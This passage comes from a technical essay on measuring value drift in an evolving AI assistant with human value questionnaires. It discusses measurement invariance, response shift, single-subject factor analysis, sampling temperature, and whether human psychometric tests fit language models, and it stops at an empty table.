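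Their verdict on gamma change involved some judgement, though. They had said they would infer gamma change if any item loaded most strongly on different factors before and after therapy. One item, about interest in things, did, but they still concluded that gamma change was absent. One such item in 41 probably matters little, but with only three items per value, as in the PVQ-RR, it would be a third of a value's scale.

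They had also dropped four items beforehand because these shared hardly any variance with the rest, and a response shift can't be detected in such items. The PVQ-RR's humility items have low reliability and could present the same problem.

### Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation

Health researchers later divided response shift into three types of their own. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, proposed that patients adapting to illness change their internal standards, their values and their idea of what quality of life is. Vanier and colleagues give an everyday example of each:

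- **Recalibration.** A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then he has a kidney stone and learns what severe pain is. His back hurts as much as before, but he now rates it 3.
- **Reprioritisation.** After a car crash leaves someone with permanent motor problems, relationships count for more in their quality of life than physical functioning does.
- **Reconceptualisation.** After a depressive illness, someone comes to see exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

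Recalibration corresponds closely to beta change and reconceptualisation to gamma change. Reprioritisation is awkward for a value questionnaire, because Sprangers and Schwartz define it as a change in the respondent's values, which is what the questionnaire is supposed to detect. Whether it counts as response shift or value drift depends on how broadly the construct is defined. Suppose the assistant comes to care more about its own team and less about strangers. If the construct is self-transcendence, which includes both benevolence and universalism, the change is reprioritisation, because the balance between the construct's parts has shifted. If benevolence and universalism are separate constructs, the same change is value drift in both. Researchers have to choose how broadly to define the construct before testing, because otherwise they could label the same result either way.

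### Oort's translation into the factor model

*Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Oort, 2005) links each type of change to a parameter of the factor model. This table applies that scheme to the item about taking care of people one is close to, following the explanation in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021).

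| Type of change | What changes in the model | How it could arise in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reconceptualisation | The item starts or stops loading on a factor | "Taking care of people" comes to mean guarding their passwords, so the item joins the security items |
| Reprioritisation | The size of the loading | Looking after its own team becomes more central to what caring means |
| Recalibration | The intercept | The same level of caring now earns a 5 instead of a 4 |
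| True change | The average of the latent variable | Caring matters more to the assistant |

With these parameters, a researcher can split a change in an item's average into parts. If $\kappa_t$ is the average latent value on occasion $t$ and $\mu_t$ the item's expected average, then

$$\mu_2 - \mu_1 = (\tau_2 - \tau_1) + (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\kappa_2 + \lambda_1(\kappa_2 - \kappa_1)$$

The terms on the right are, in order, recalibration, reprioritisation and true change. Suppose the item's intercept rises from 2.0 to 2.2, its loading from 0.8 to 0.9, and the average latent value from 3 to 3.2. The expected rating then rises by 0.68, from 4.4 to 5.08. Recalibration accounts for 0.20 of the rise and reprioritisation for 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32. True change, or value drift, accounts for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is less than a quarter of the rise.

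The split between recalibration and reprioritisation depends on where the researcher puts the zero of the latent variable, which is arbitrary. If the researcher puts it at the March average, as most do, the same data give 0.50 for recalibration and 0.02 for reprioritisation, while true change stays at 0.16. A researcher who wants to know whether the assistant's values drifted can therefore use the true change figure, but should be wary of any claim about which kind of response shift occurred.

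### Finding the item that changed

Oort's method has four steps. The researcher finds a model that fits both occasions, then constrains all loadings and intercepts together to be equal across them. If the fit becomes significantly worse, they search for the parameters responsible and free them one at a time. Finally, they compare the latent means, accounting for the response shifts.

*Response shift after coronary revascularization*, a study of patients before and after a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, gives an example of this. Requiring equality raised chi-square by 25.9 for 14 degrees of freedom (p = 0.027). Freeing one loading, for the score on physical limitations in daily roles, and one intercept, for vitality, then gave a model that fitted about as well as the unrestricted one. Both shifts were small (0.12 and −0.14 standard deviations), and the evidence for each was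 modest (p = 0.014 and 0.013). If 14 independent parameters had really stayed the same, at least one would reach 0.014 by chance in about 18% of studies. The overall test gives some protection against this, which is a good reason to run it first.

The search can also have more than one answer. Verdam and colleagues describe a case in which freeing the intercept of either "family relations" or "friendships" improves the fit equally, and freeing one makes it unnecessary to free the other. They advise trying several sequences to see which shifts keep turning up, and using knowledge of the patients to choose among the rest. They accept that different researchers may reach different conclusions. For an agent, the company's record of what entered its memory between the two dates could serve the same purpose as a patient's medical history.

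Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, call a failure of longitudinal invariance necessary but not sufficient evidence of a response shift. The failure may also occur because respondents want to look good, or to justify the effort they have put into a treatment. Verdam and colleagues give another example. If ratings of pain fall further than ratings of other physical symptoms, patients may have become used to the pain, which is recalibration, or they may have taken painkillers, which is a real change in pain alone. The factor model gives the same result for both.

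Sprangers and colleagues use the term response shift only when the meaning of the evaluation has changed. By this definition, an assistant that raises its ratings because it was told to sound upbeat has not undergone a response shift, since it still understands caring the same way. A broader definition, which includes any change in how the respondent uses the scale, covers this case. Under either definition, the higher score is not evidence of value drift.

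### What the remedies assume

Researchers may still be able to make the comparison when some parameters have changed. Suppose the assistant's level of caring appears to have risen by 0.5 units when estimated from caring item A alone, but not at all when estimated from item B or item C alone. For simplicity, assume that all three loadings are 1 and that sampling error is negligible.

**Partial invariance** keeps some items equal across occasions and frees the others. The equal items, called anchors, put scores from different dates on the same scale. With B and C as anchors, caring did not change and A's intercept rose by 0.5. With A as the only anchor, caring rose by 0.5 and the intercepts of B and C both fell by 0.5. Both versions reproduce the averages perfectly. Researchers would choose the first because it needs only one item to have changed, but this is a preference for simple explanations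 that the data don't confirm. The usual advice is to keep at least two anchors, so a value measured with three items can have only one freed item.

**Approximate invariance**, which Muthén and Asparouhov proposed, lets every parameter differ a little. It combines the data with a Bayesian prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible beforehand. A typical prior for the difference between two intercepts has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, so about 95% of differences should fall within 0.2 of zero. In the example, this prior spreads the disagreement across the items. Caring rises by about 0.17, A's intercept rises by 0.33, and the intercepts of B and C fall by 0.17 each. The method works best when the differences are small and cancel out. A's 0.33 is more than three prior standard deviations from zero, a sign that this condition doesn't hold here.

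**Alignment**, also from Asparouhov and Muthén, starts from the configural model and estimates the latent averages and variances that make the remaining differences between parameters as small as possible. It penalises each difference by roughly its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several small ones. The total is √0.5, or about 0.71, if caring did not change, about 1.39 if it rose by 0.17, and about 1.41 if it rose by 0.5. The alignment solution is therefore that caring stayed the same and item A changed. The method assumes that most items are nearly invariant and a few are not.

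So the same data give a rise of 0, 0.17 or 0.5, depending on how the researcher assumes response shifts are distributed across items. No method can correct for a shift that affected all three items equally.

Bedeian and colleagues designed another method for use with a single respondent. At both times, the respondent rates how things are and how they would like them to be. The researcher then fits a straight line that predicts the respondent's later ideal ratings from the earlier ones. If the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, the respondent's scale has not changed. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.5, the respondent now rates everything half a point higher, so the researcher raises an earlier rating of 3 to 3.5 before comparing it with a later 4, which halves the apparent rise.

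This method is convenient for a single agent because it needs no sample of respondents, but it assumes that ideals cannot truly change, so any movement in them must come from the scale or from a new understanding of the attribute. Ratings of ideals are very close to ratings of values. If the assistant's values drifted, its ideal ratings would move too, and the correction would remove the drift the company was looking for. Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, compared the method with a rival one for individuals and concluded that it can cause serious problems of interpretation.

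### Value questionnaires across countries

Whether Schwartz's values pass an invariance test depends heavily on the method. Across 49 cultural groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for almost all of the 19 values, which is not enough to compare the groups' averages. An earlier version of the questionnaire, tested in eight countries, reached exact scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values. In 2014 Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues reanalysed the eight-country data with the approximate method, and all 19 values passed.

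The 2014 result could mean that the exact test rejected nine values over differences too small to matter, or that the approximate test accepts differences that are too large. The researchers said simulations would have to determine how much variance the prior should allow. A company that tested its assistant with only the approximate method would be using the more lenient test.

These comparisons are between different people who speak different languages. An agent tested twice answers the same wording in the same language, so translation can't cause a failure. But a person's understanding of "people she is close to" is probably more stable over six months than that of an agent whose memory files the company can rewrite in an afternoon.

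### The dispute over whether invariance matters

Some researchers think the field makes too much of non-invariance. Lindell and Drexler (1979), in *Issues in Using Survey Methods For Measuring Organizational Change*, used psychometric principles and an invented data set to argue that others had greatly overstated the implications of a theory that distinguishes types of change. Christian Welzel and colleagues argued more broadly in 2021 that non-invariance is an overstated problem in comparisons between countries.

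Their main argument is that a test can fail because a country's average answer lies near the end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, the variance of answers with average $m$ can be at most $(6-m)(m-1)$, which is 6.25 for an average of 3.5 but only 0.96 for an average of 5.8. In a country where nearly everyone strongly endorses a value, the answers hardly vary, so the items correlate weakly and their loadings look small. The questionnaire then fails the invariance test, though the only difference may be that people there care more about the value. The constructs on which countries differ most, which are the ones most worth comparing, are therefore the most likely to fail. Welzel and colleagues suggest judging a measure by whether countries' scores correlate with other differences between the countries as theory predicts.

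Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that this check assumes what it is meant to show. If the scores are not comparable, their correlation with an outside criterion may itself come from the differences in measurement.

The argument about the ends of the scale also applies to an agent. If the assistant's ratings rose from about 4 to nearly 6, its repeated answers would vary less in September, and the test of equal loadings might fail for that reason alone. A company should check whether the ratings are near the end of the scale before it attributes the failure to a response shift. Models with thresholds should reduce the problem, since they account for the ceiling.

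The remedy carries over less well. Welzel and colleagues can compare dozens of countries, each with an average over many people. One agent tested in March and September gives only two data points, and any two measures that both changed between two dates correlate perfectly, at +1 or −1. Twelve monthly tests would be better, but the caring score and the number of times the assistant offers help might both rise only because its memory is growing. Meuleman's objection also applies to the criterion, because the assistant may offer more help in September if its colleagues have started bringing it different problems. Outside evidence is still worth collecting, but the company would have to keep the situations the same.

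Researchers comparing several models can fall back on the models' rank order, but a single agent compared with itself also lacks other models to be ranked against. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty language models scenarios with two defensible options and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. The models kept roughly the same order even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, so a researcher could use that order to find which model leans furthest towards tradition. The agent's 19 values can still be ranked against each other, but a response shift in only some items can change that ranking, as it can change centred scores.

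## Who counts as the respondent when there is one agent

The invariance tests compare how answers vary across many respondents, but the company has only one assistant. The covariance of two caring items is $\lambda_j \lambda_k \psi$, where $\psi$ is the variance of the latent value among respondents. A single assistant on a single day in March has only one level of the latent value, so $\psi$ is 0 and the covariance is 0 whatever the loadings are. The company can't tell whether a loading has changed, because loadings of 0.8 and 0.933 predict the same data.

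So a researcher has to get variation from somewhere else. There are four obvious sources, and an invariance test means something different with each.

| Source of variation | What the covariances reflect | What invariance between March and September would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, one respondent each | How separately trained systems differ | The items still relate in the same way to differences between models |
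| One model under many personas | How the model portrays different kinds of people | The model's portrayal of people has kept its structure |
| Many forks of one snapshot | How different experiences move one agent's answers | Experience still moves the items in the same proportions |
| One agent on many occasions | Which of the agent's answers rise and fall together over time | Its fluctuations had the same structure early and late in the period |

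### Models, personas and forks

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models and counted each model as one respondent. They counted two sizes of the same model family as two respondents because developers train each size separately. Models in the same family probably share a lot of training data, though, so their answers may not be fully independent.

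Fifty-six respondents are also too few to analyse the whole PVQ-RR at once. With 57 items and 56 respondents, some combinations of items have no variance in the sample, and the usual estimation method fails. The researcher would have to analyse a few values at a time. Even then, a successful test would mostly be evidence about the questionnaire, because the company's assistant would be only one of the 56 respondents. Its answers could relate quite differently to the values being measured without much effect on the fit.

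Personas are an easier way to get many respondents from one model. Rozen and colleagues ran each of their models 300 times under each of five prompts. One prompt gave only the plain instructions, and the others told the model to answer as a person with a certain name, as someone of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as a person who holds a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Cipriani and colleagues also used personas, simulating 331 men and women.

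When a researcher instructs a model to adopt personas, those instructions create the latent variance. The covariances then reflect what the model has learned about which priorities go together in people. If the assistant passed an invariance test on such data, the company would know that it still portrays a caring person and an ambitious person as it did in March. But the assistant could keep portraying both convincingly while its own priorities change. The number of runs can also overstate the number of respondents. Rozen and colleagues took their value instructions from a list of 20 short descriptions and used a male and a female version of the questionnaire, so their 300 runs contained at most 40 different prompts.

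With forks, the researcher starts many copies from one snapshot and gives each a different experience, such as a different month of project notes. The copies begin with the same weights and memory, so any lasting difference between them comes from those experiences. This design is closer to the company's question, because each fork is something its assistant could have become. The results depend on the experiences the researcher chooses. If none of them affects how much the agent prioritises caring, $\psi$ for caring stays near zero and the test has almost no variance to analyse. If the notes that emphasise kindness also always emphasise caution, caring and security will covary in the answers for that reason alone.

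### Why a structure between respondents may not hold within one

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing, where speed and errors are positively related within a person but negatively related between people. A person who has to type faster than usual makes more errors, but fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because skilled typists are both quicker and more accurate.

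The same can happen with values. Here are invented scores for three assistants, with caring first and achievement second.

| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 3.0, 3.4 | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.4, 3.0 |
| Assistant B | 4.0, 4.4 | 4.2, 4.2 | 4.4, 4.0 |
| Assistant C | 5.0, 5.4 | 5.2, 5.2 | 5.4, 5.0 |

On every date, assistants with higher caring scores also have higher achievement scores, with a correlation of exactly +1, but within each assistant achievement falls as caring rises, with a correlation of exactly −1. Pooling all nine pairs gives +0.92. With many assistants like these, comparing them in March and again in September would show the same structure, so the questionnaire would look invariant. The company would still be wrong to infer that its own assistant becomes more ambitious as it becomes more caring.

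The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that the structure found between individuals matches the structure within each one only if the process is ergodic, a term he took from physics. Borsboom and Haslbeck explain that an ergodic process must be stationary, so that, for example, it has no trend over time, and homogeneous, which means that the same model generates every individual's behaviour. Individuals are then largely interchangeable, like the particles of a gas. Molenaar and Campbell say in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet such conditions. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a page on a Utrecht University website, quotes Molenaar's conclusion about his field: "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual".

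Forks of one snapshot are closer to interchangeable than any two people are, since they share their weights and their past. Different models are not, because each has its own training. But an evolving agent is unlikely to be stationary in any of the four designs, because its memory keeps growing and its values may show the trend the company is looking for. So we can't assume that the structure found by comparing forks on one date, even in a well-run study, matches the structure of one agent's changes over six months.

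Comparisons between respondents can still help explain individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing people. They suggest stating a theory precisely enough, in equations or a simulation, that it predicts both differences between people and changes within one person, so that either kind of data can count against it. A theory of how notes and instructions change a language model's ratings could be tested on forks and then on a single agent. Without such a theory, applying results from many respondents to one agent is a guess, though it may be a reasonable one when the respondents are forks.

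### Cattell's single-subject factor analysis

Borsboom and Haslbeck describe Raymond Cattell's "data box", which has individuals along one side, variables along another and occasions along the third. Ordinary factor analysis uses a slice of the box with many people on one occasion. Cattell also analysed the slice with one person on many occasions, a method he called P-technique.

If the assistant answered the PVQ-RR every day from March through August, the company would have 184 rows, one per day, and 57 columns, one per item. A loading would then be how much an answer changes on days when the assistant's latent caring is one unit higher. To test invariance, the company could compare the loadings and intercepts from the first three months with those from the last three. It would also need to keep the assistant from storing its answers.

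Ordinary factor analysis assumes that the rows are independent, which they are not here, because Tuesday's memory contains most of Monday's. Dynamic factor analysis keeps the measurement equation and adds one for how the latent value carries over from day to day:

$$\eta_t = \alpha + \beta\,\eta_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of yesterday's level that persists, $\zeta_t$ is whatever is new today, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Persistence also reduces how much the company learns from each day. For estimating an average level, $n$ days are equivalent to roughly $n(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ independent days, so with a $\beta$ of 0.8, the 184 days are equivalent to about 20.

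A more awkward problem is that the method needs the assistant's caring to fluctuate, since otherwise there is no variance to analyse. The standard version also assumes that the caring has no trend, so a steady upward drift violates its stationarity assumption. The method therefore works best for an agent whose caring varies around a constant level, and the company is probably least worried about that kind of agent.

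Molenaar (2016), in *Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Methodology*, favours versions of the model in which the loadings may change over time. Sterba and Bauer had objected that a factor whose loadings change no longer has the same meaning, which is the usual argument for metric invariance. Molenaar replies that a nonlinear transformation can reveal a factor that stays the same while the loadings change, but he acknowledges that this reply needs more elaboration and successful empirical applications. Until then, a company should treat changing loadings in its assistant as a failure of invariance. Molenaar also mentions models that divide one subject's record into stretches with constant dynamics. Such models might detect a change in the dynamics of an agent's answers in the week someone installed a new skill.

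Molenaar's objection to ordinary methods extends to reliability. Most questionnaires rest on classical test theory, the framework behind measures such as Cronbach's alpha, and he argues that its results do not validly apply to individual assessment. For the PVQ-RR, alpha describes how consistently the items for a value separate people from one another, not how well they would track one person from month to month, let alone one agent. Molenaar recommends analysing each individual first and only then looking for what generalises, and a company with several assistants could do the same.

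### Value structure within people

Psychologists established Schwartz's circle mostly by comparing people. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) call this a simplification in *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* and distinguish four structures. A value trait is the priority a person generally gives a value, and a value state is how much that value matters in what they are doing at the moment. Traits and states can each have a structure between people and a structure within a person.

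The PVQ-RR measures general priorities, and researchers have validated it mainly on differences between people. If daily ratings from a single assistant depended on its current task, they would instead reflect value states within one agent. For example, an assistant that has just spent a day on a security breach may rate safety higher until other work fills its context. Evidence for the circular structure of human value traits would not automatically apply to the structure of these states.

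There is still reason to expect some circle within a single respondent, because Schwartz claimed that the circle arises from the compatibilities and conflicts people experience as they act. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues tested this in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* by sampling 13,873 acts by 374 people in real time. That is about 37 acts each, which is a lot for a study of people but few for estimating a separate factor model for every person. An assistant could easily supply more. But an agent rating portraits faces no such conflict, because it can give both obedience and independence a 6. It does face one when it has to follow a rule or break it, so the circle may be easier to find in its actions than in its ratings.

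Borg, Hertel and Hermann's *Age and Personal Values* gives an example of what the company would hope to see. Using two representative surveys, they found largely the same circular structure of values at different ages, both across and within individuals, although older people gave more priority to conservation and self-transcendence. But the study compared age groups, so it doesn't show that any particular person's structure stayed the same as they grew older.

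"Within individuals" can also refer to one person's profile on one occasion, and this sense is useful because it needs no variation across respondents or dates. If an assistant's values follow the circle, its centred scores should be highest for one value, fall gradually on both sides and be lowest on the opposite side. A simple version is

$$c_v \approx a \cos(\theta_v - \varphi)$$

where $\theta_v$ is the position of value $v$ on the circle, $\varphi$ is the position of the peak and $a$ is how strongly the assistant favours it. The company could fit this curve to the 19 scores from March and again to those from September. A shift in the peak with an equally good fit would look more like value drift than a change in a few scattered scores would. However, the theory fixes only the order of the values, so the exact positions would have to come from human data, and a response shift that happened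 to follow the circle would look the same.

### What temperature adds

Repeating the questionnaire on one day looks like an easy way to get more data. Whether the answers differ depends on the temperature. A language model computes a score $s_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and at temperature $T$ it gives that answer with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_m/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1. The model then gives the same answer on every run, except when small numerical differences between runs occasionally change it. Rozen and colleagues could not compute correlations for one of their models at temperature 0 because some values had no variance across runs, and a correlation requires dividing by each value's standard deviation.

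Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a change. Suppose that at temperature 1 the assistant answers 4 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49 in March, and that these probabilities are reversed in September. Its expected rating rises only from 4.49 to 4.51, but its recorded rating at temperature 0 jumps from 4 to 5. A much larger change would not show up at temperature 0 if the most likely rating stayed the same.

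At sampling temperatures above zero, repeated runs vary, but the agent's state is the same each time, so its values are too. If the model answers each item in a fresh session, the draws are independent, so the variation goes into the residuals and the covariances between items stay near zero. Three hundred such runs describe one state's answers very precisely, but they still count as one respondent.

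If the model answers all the items in one session, its earlier answers can create covariances between items. A model that happens to draw a 5 for the first caring item has that 5 in its context when it reaches the second, and may match it. Across runs, the caring items would then rise and fall together, and a factor analysis would find a latent variable that began as a random draw. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items in one prompt, while Meyer and colleagues began a new chat for each item in their main analysis. A value that existed only as consistency within a session would vanish when the session ended, so it would not help a company predict the model's behavior in later sessions, even if one argued that such consistency is all that having a value amounts to for a language model.

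Meyer and colleagues could use temperature 0 because their variation came from differences between models. For one agent, it makes more sense to estimate the expected rating in each state. This can be done by averaging many draws or, when the weights are public, by reading the probabilities of the ratings directly, as Meyer and colleagues did in some of their checks. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of 25 independent draws has a standard error of 0.1. The company would then have one fairly precise row for each state, but would still need many different states for a factor analysis.

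### Whether it is still the same respondent

All of this assumes that the respondent in September is the same one as in March. Meyer and colleagues treat a model in its default state as the respondent but say that what counts as a "model individual" is still an open question. If the trained system is the individual, the assistant is still the same respondent after six months of notes. Persona studies imply a different answer, because they get hundreds of respondents from one set of weights by changing the prompt.

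Suppose the provider retires the assistant's base model in June, and the company moves the memory files and skills to the replacement model. The assistant still has the same name and the same information about everyone's projects. Its colleagues would probably say it is the same assistant, but anyone who identifies it with its weights would say it is a new assistant with the old one's notes. Psychology offers little guidance because human respondents keep the same brain between measurements.

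The company can test part of the problem by treating the two base models as groups in an invariance test. It could give the old and new models the same memory on the same day and check whether the items work the same way for both. If they don't, the company can't compare the March and September scores directly. Even if they do, and the comparison is sound, the test doesn't show whether the old and new assistants are the same respondent, since a questionnaire can be invariant between two strangers. If the assistant's caring score jumped on the day of the replacement, calling the difference value drift would still be misleading, because the company would have replaced one set of priorities with another.

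Such replacements can be hard to notice. Meyer and colleagues queried ten proprietary models about personality on 15 April 2026 and about risk on 27 May. Counting each model as one respondent assumes that its provider changed nothing important in those six weeks. They note that one identifier they used, for a preview version of Google's Gemini, has since been retired. A researcher who hadn't kept that model's answers could not collect them again.

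Copying raises the opposite problem. If a company gives one snapshot to 100 users, the 100 copies are at first the same respondent, and their answers differ only by sampling. The copies then diverge with use. A researcher could measure how far this has gone by asking each copy the same questions several times and calculating

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{copies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{copies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

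where $\sigma^2_{\text{copies}}$ is the variance of the copies' true expected ratings and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of repeated answers from a single copy. On the day of copying, $\rho$ is 0. If the copies' variance later reaches 0.05 while the noise variance is 0.20, $\rho$ is 0.2, so a fifth of the variation in single answers comes from differences between copies. On this measure, the copies become separate respondents by degrees, and no particular date marks the change.

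How to define the respondent depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know whether it can still trust the assistant that handles its clients, the respondent is whatever system is doing that job, even after a change of base model. If it wants to know whether six months of experience changed the assistant's values, a new base model starts a new series of measurements.

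## Whether language models' answers fit the structure of human questionnaires

If the assistant's loadings and intercepts match in March and September, the company knows that the PVQ-RR measured the same thing on both dates, but not that it measured values. A questionnaire could pass every level of invariance and still record little more than the assistant's habit of picking high numbers. Researchers disagree about whether human questionnaires measure what they were written to measure when a language model answers them.

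### Why human tests may not transfer

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who read a language model's scores on human tests as human traits make an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing they are measuring. The paper compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

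Part of Sühr and colleagues' argument is that language models don't belong to the population a questionnaire was developed on, which they call population mismatch. Psychologists choose items and estimate loadings using answers from a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, so the loadings describe how those people's answers vary together. The test will still produce a score for a language model, but there is no reason to expect that score to mean the same thing or predict the same behaviour as it would for someone in the group. Sühr and colleagues compare this to giving young children a university entrance exam.

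They also describe a construct mismatch, which could remain even if the loadings agreed. Psychologists define human personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and bodies and social lives shape those differences. A language model's behaviour may have different regularities, so different attributes may be worth measuring. The same worry applies to Schwartz's values, which he traces to the needs of organisms and groups.

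They object that the usual experiment in existing research could hardly have failed. A researcher gives a model a Big Five test, the standard inventory of five broad personality traits, and reports that its scores look human. But average human scores on a scale from 1 to 5 are close to the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. About half the items on such tests are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. A model that gives the same answer to every item therefore also scores near the middle once the researcher reverses the scores of those items. If the model's scores had differed from human ones, the researcher could have called that a different personality.

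Sühr, Dorner and others reported in 2023 that language models' answers to personality inventories did not vary in the patterns that people's answers do. Lin notes that models in that work agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Later factor analyses by other groups also found that factor models developed on human answers fit language models' answers poorly.

Sühr and colleagues propose testing measurement invariance between people and models, using Meredith's definition with "human or model" as the grouping variable. If invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct works differently in models. They do not claim that models have no personality, and they think nobody can prove that.

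The company may not need to pass that test. It wants to compare the assistant with its earlier self, so it needs the caring items to measure one attribute of the assistant in the same way on both dates. That attribute could be real and worth tracking even if it is not what people mean by benevolence. But the company could no longer rely on Schwartz's research to identify the attribute or predict what a change in it would lead to.

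### Validating a measure step by step

Lin also thinks that researchers can't assume a human measure transfers to a language model, but treats this as a gap that evidence can fill. The evidence needed depends on the claim. Using a model to sort survey comments requires showing that the sorting is accurate and reliable. Saying that a model has a trait also requires evidence for construct validity. Saying that a model simulates people requires showing that it matches human data and keeps matching when the wording changes. Claims about human thought processes need the most evidence. "The assistant's ratings rose" therefore needs much less evidence than "the assistant values caring more".

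Lin calls this a dual-validity framework because it combines psychometric evidence about what a score means with experimenters' standards for causal claims. The company needs both to say that six months of work made the assistant more caring. Even if the ratings measure caring, they may have changed because the provider silently updated the model between the two dates or because someone changed the temperature.

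Reliability comes first in this framework because a measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation can be at most about 0.63, even if the underlying attribute predicts the criterion perfectly.

Reliable scores alone do not show that a questionnaire measures a language model's personality. Lin cites research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, kept stable Big Five scores for about four months and across two versions. In a person, such scores would suggest a stable personality. But the researchers could shift the same model's scores by assigning it a personality in the prompt, and Lin suspects that this stability may only reflect familiar test items triggering familiar text.

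Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt at such a validation in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two personality inventories, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related attributes. They combined 50 short self-descriptions (such as "My favorite holiday is Halloween") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

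They checked whether the items for each trait agreed with each other, whether scores for the same trait correlated across the two inventories, and whether those correlations were higher than the ones between different traits by an average of at least 0.40. "Base" models in the table were trained only to predict text, while instruction-tuned models were also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training | Correlation between matching traits | Gap over non-matching traits |
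|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |

In tests by Serapio-García and colleagues, the base models failed and the large instruction-tuned ones mostly did well. Reliability was in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, while Cronbach's alpha for its base version ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. They also used some PVQ-RR scales. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security, and in Flan-PaLM 540B conscientiousness correlated with those values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59, respectively.

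These results make it hard to maintain that models' answers to human questionnaires never have a human structure, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests. The simulated respondents were one model playing different characters, so the correlations show that the model keeps a character consistent from one questionnaire to another. Most of the related attributes were also measured by questionnaires that the same characters answered. Questionnaires can agree very well with one another and still not match behaviour, as Contreras (2026) found in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

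### Separating trait from response bias

A respondent who agrees with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" may just tend to agree, and the two answers don't describe a level of extraversion. Meyer and colleagues based a measurement on this observation. They gave their 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had already answered, and a set of risk questionnaires and choice tasks that 1,507 people had already completed. These made up 29 instruments, counting each scale or task for a single trait as one.

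They model the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $m$ is the middle of the scale, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level.
- $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
- $b_i$ is the response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says.
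- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

In a choice task, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a problem where the risky option has the label A instead of B.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The respondent's mean answers to forward-keyed items ($F$) and reverse-keyed items ($R$) are then

$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad\qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the two equations isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

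$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i - R_i) \qquad\qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i + R_i) - m$$

A talkative person who averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed ones has an estimated trait level of 4.2 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to every item has an estimated trait level of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1.

The same equations give a simple test for a whole group of respondents. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance between $F$ and $R$ across respondents is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$, ignoring what is left of the noise. Their correlation $\rho$ is therefore the covariance divided by that sum, and the bias's share of the systematic differences between respondents is

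$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is −1 if respondents differ only in the trait and +1 if they differ only in bias. Meyer and colleagues found that the correlations for models and people had opposite signs on all five traits.

| Trait | Correlation in 56 models | Correlation in 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
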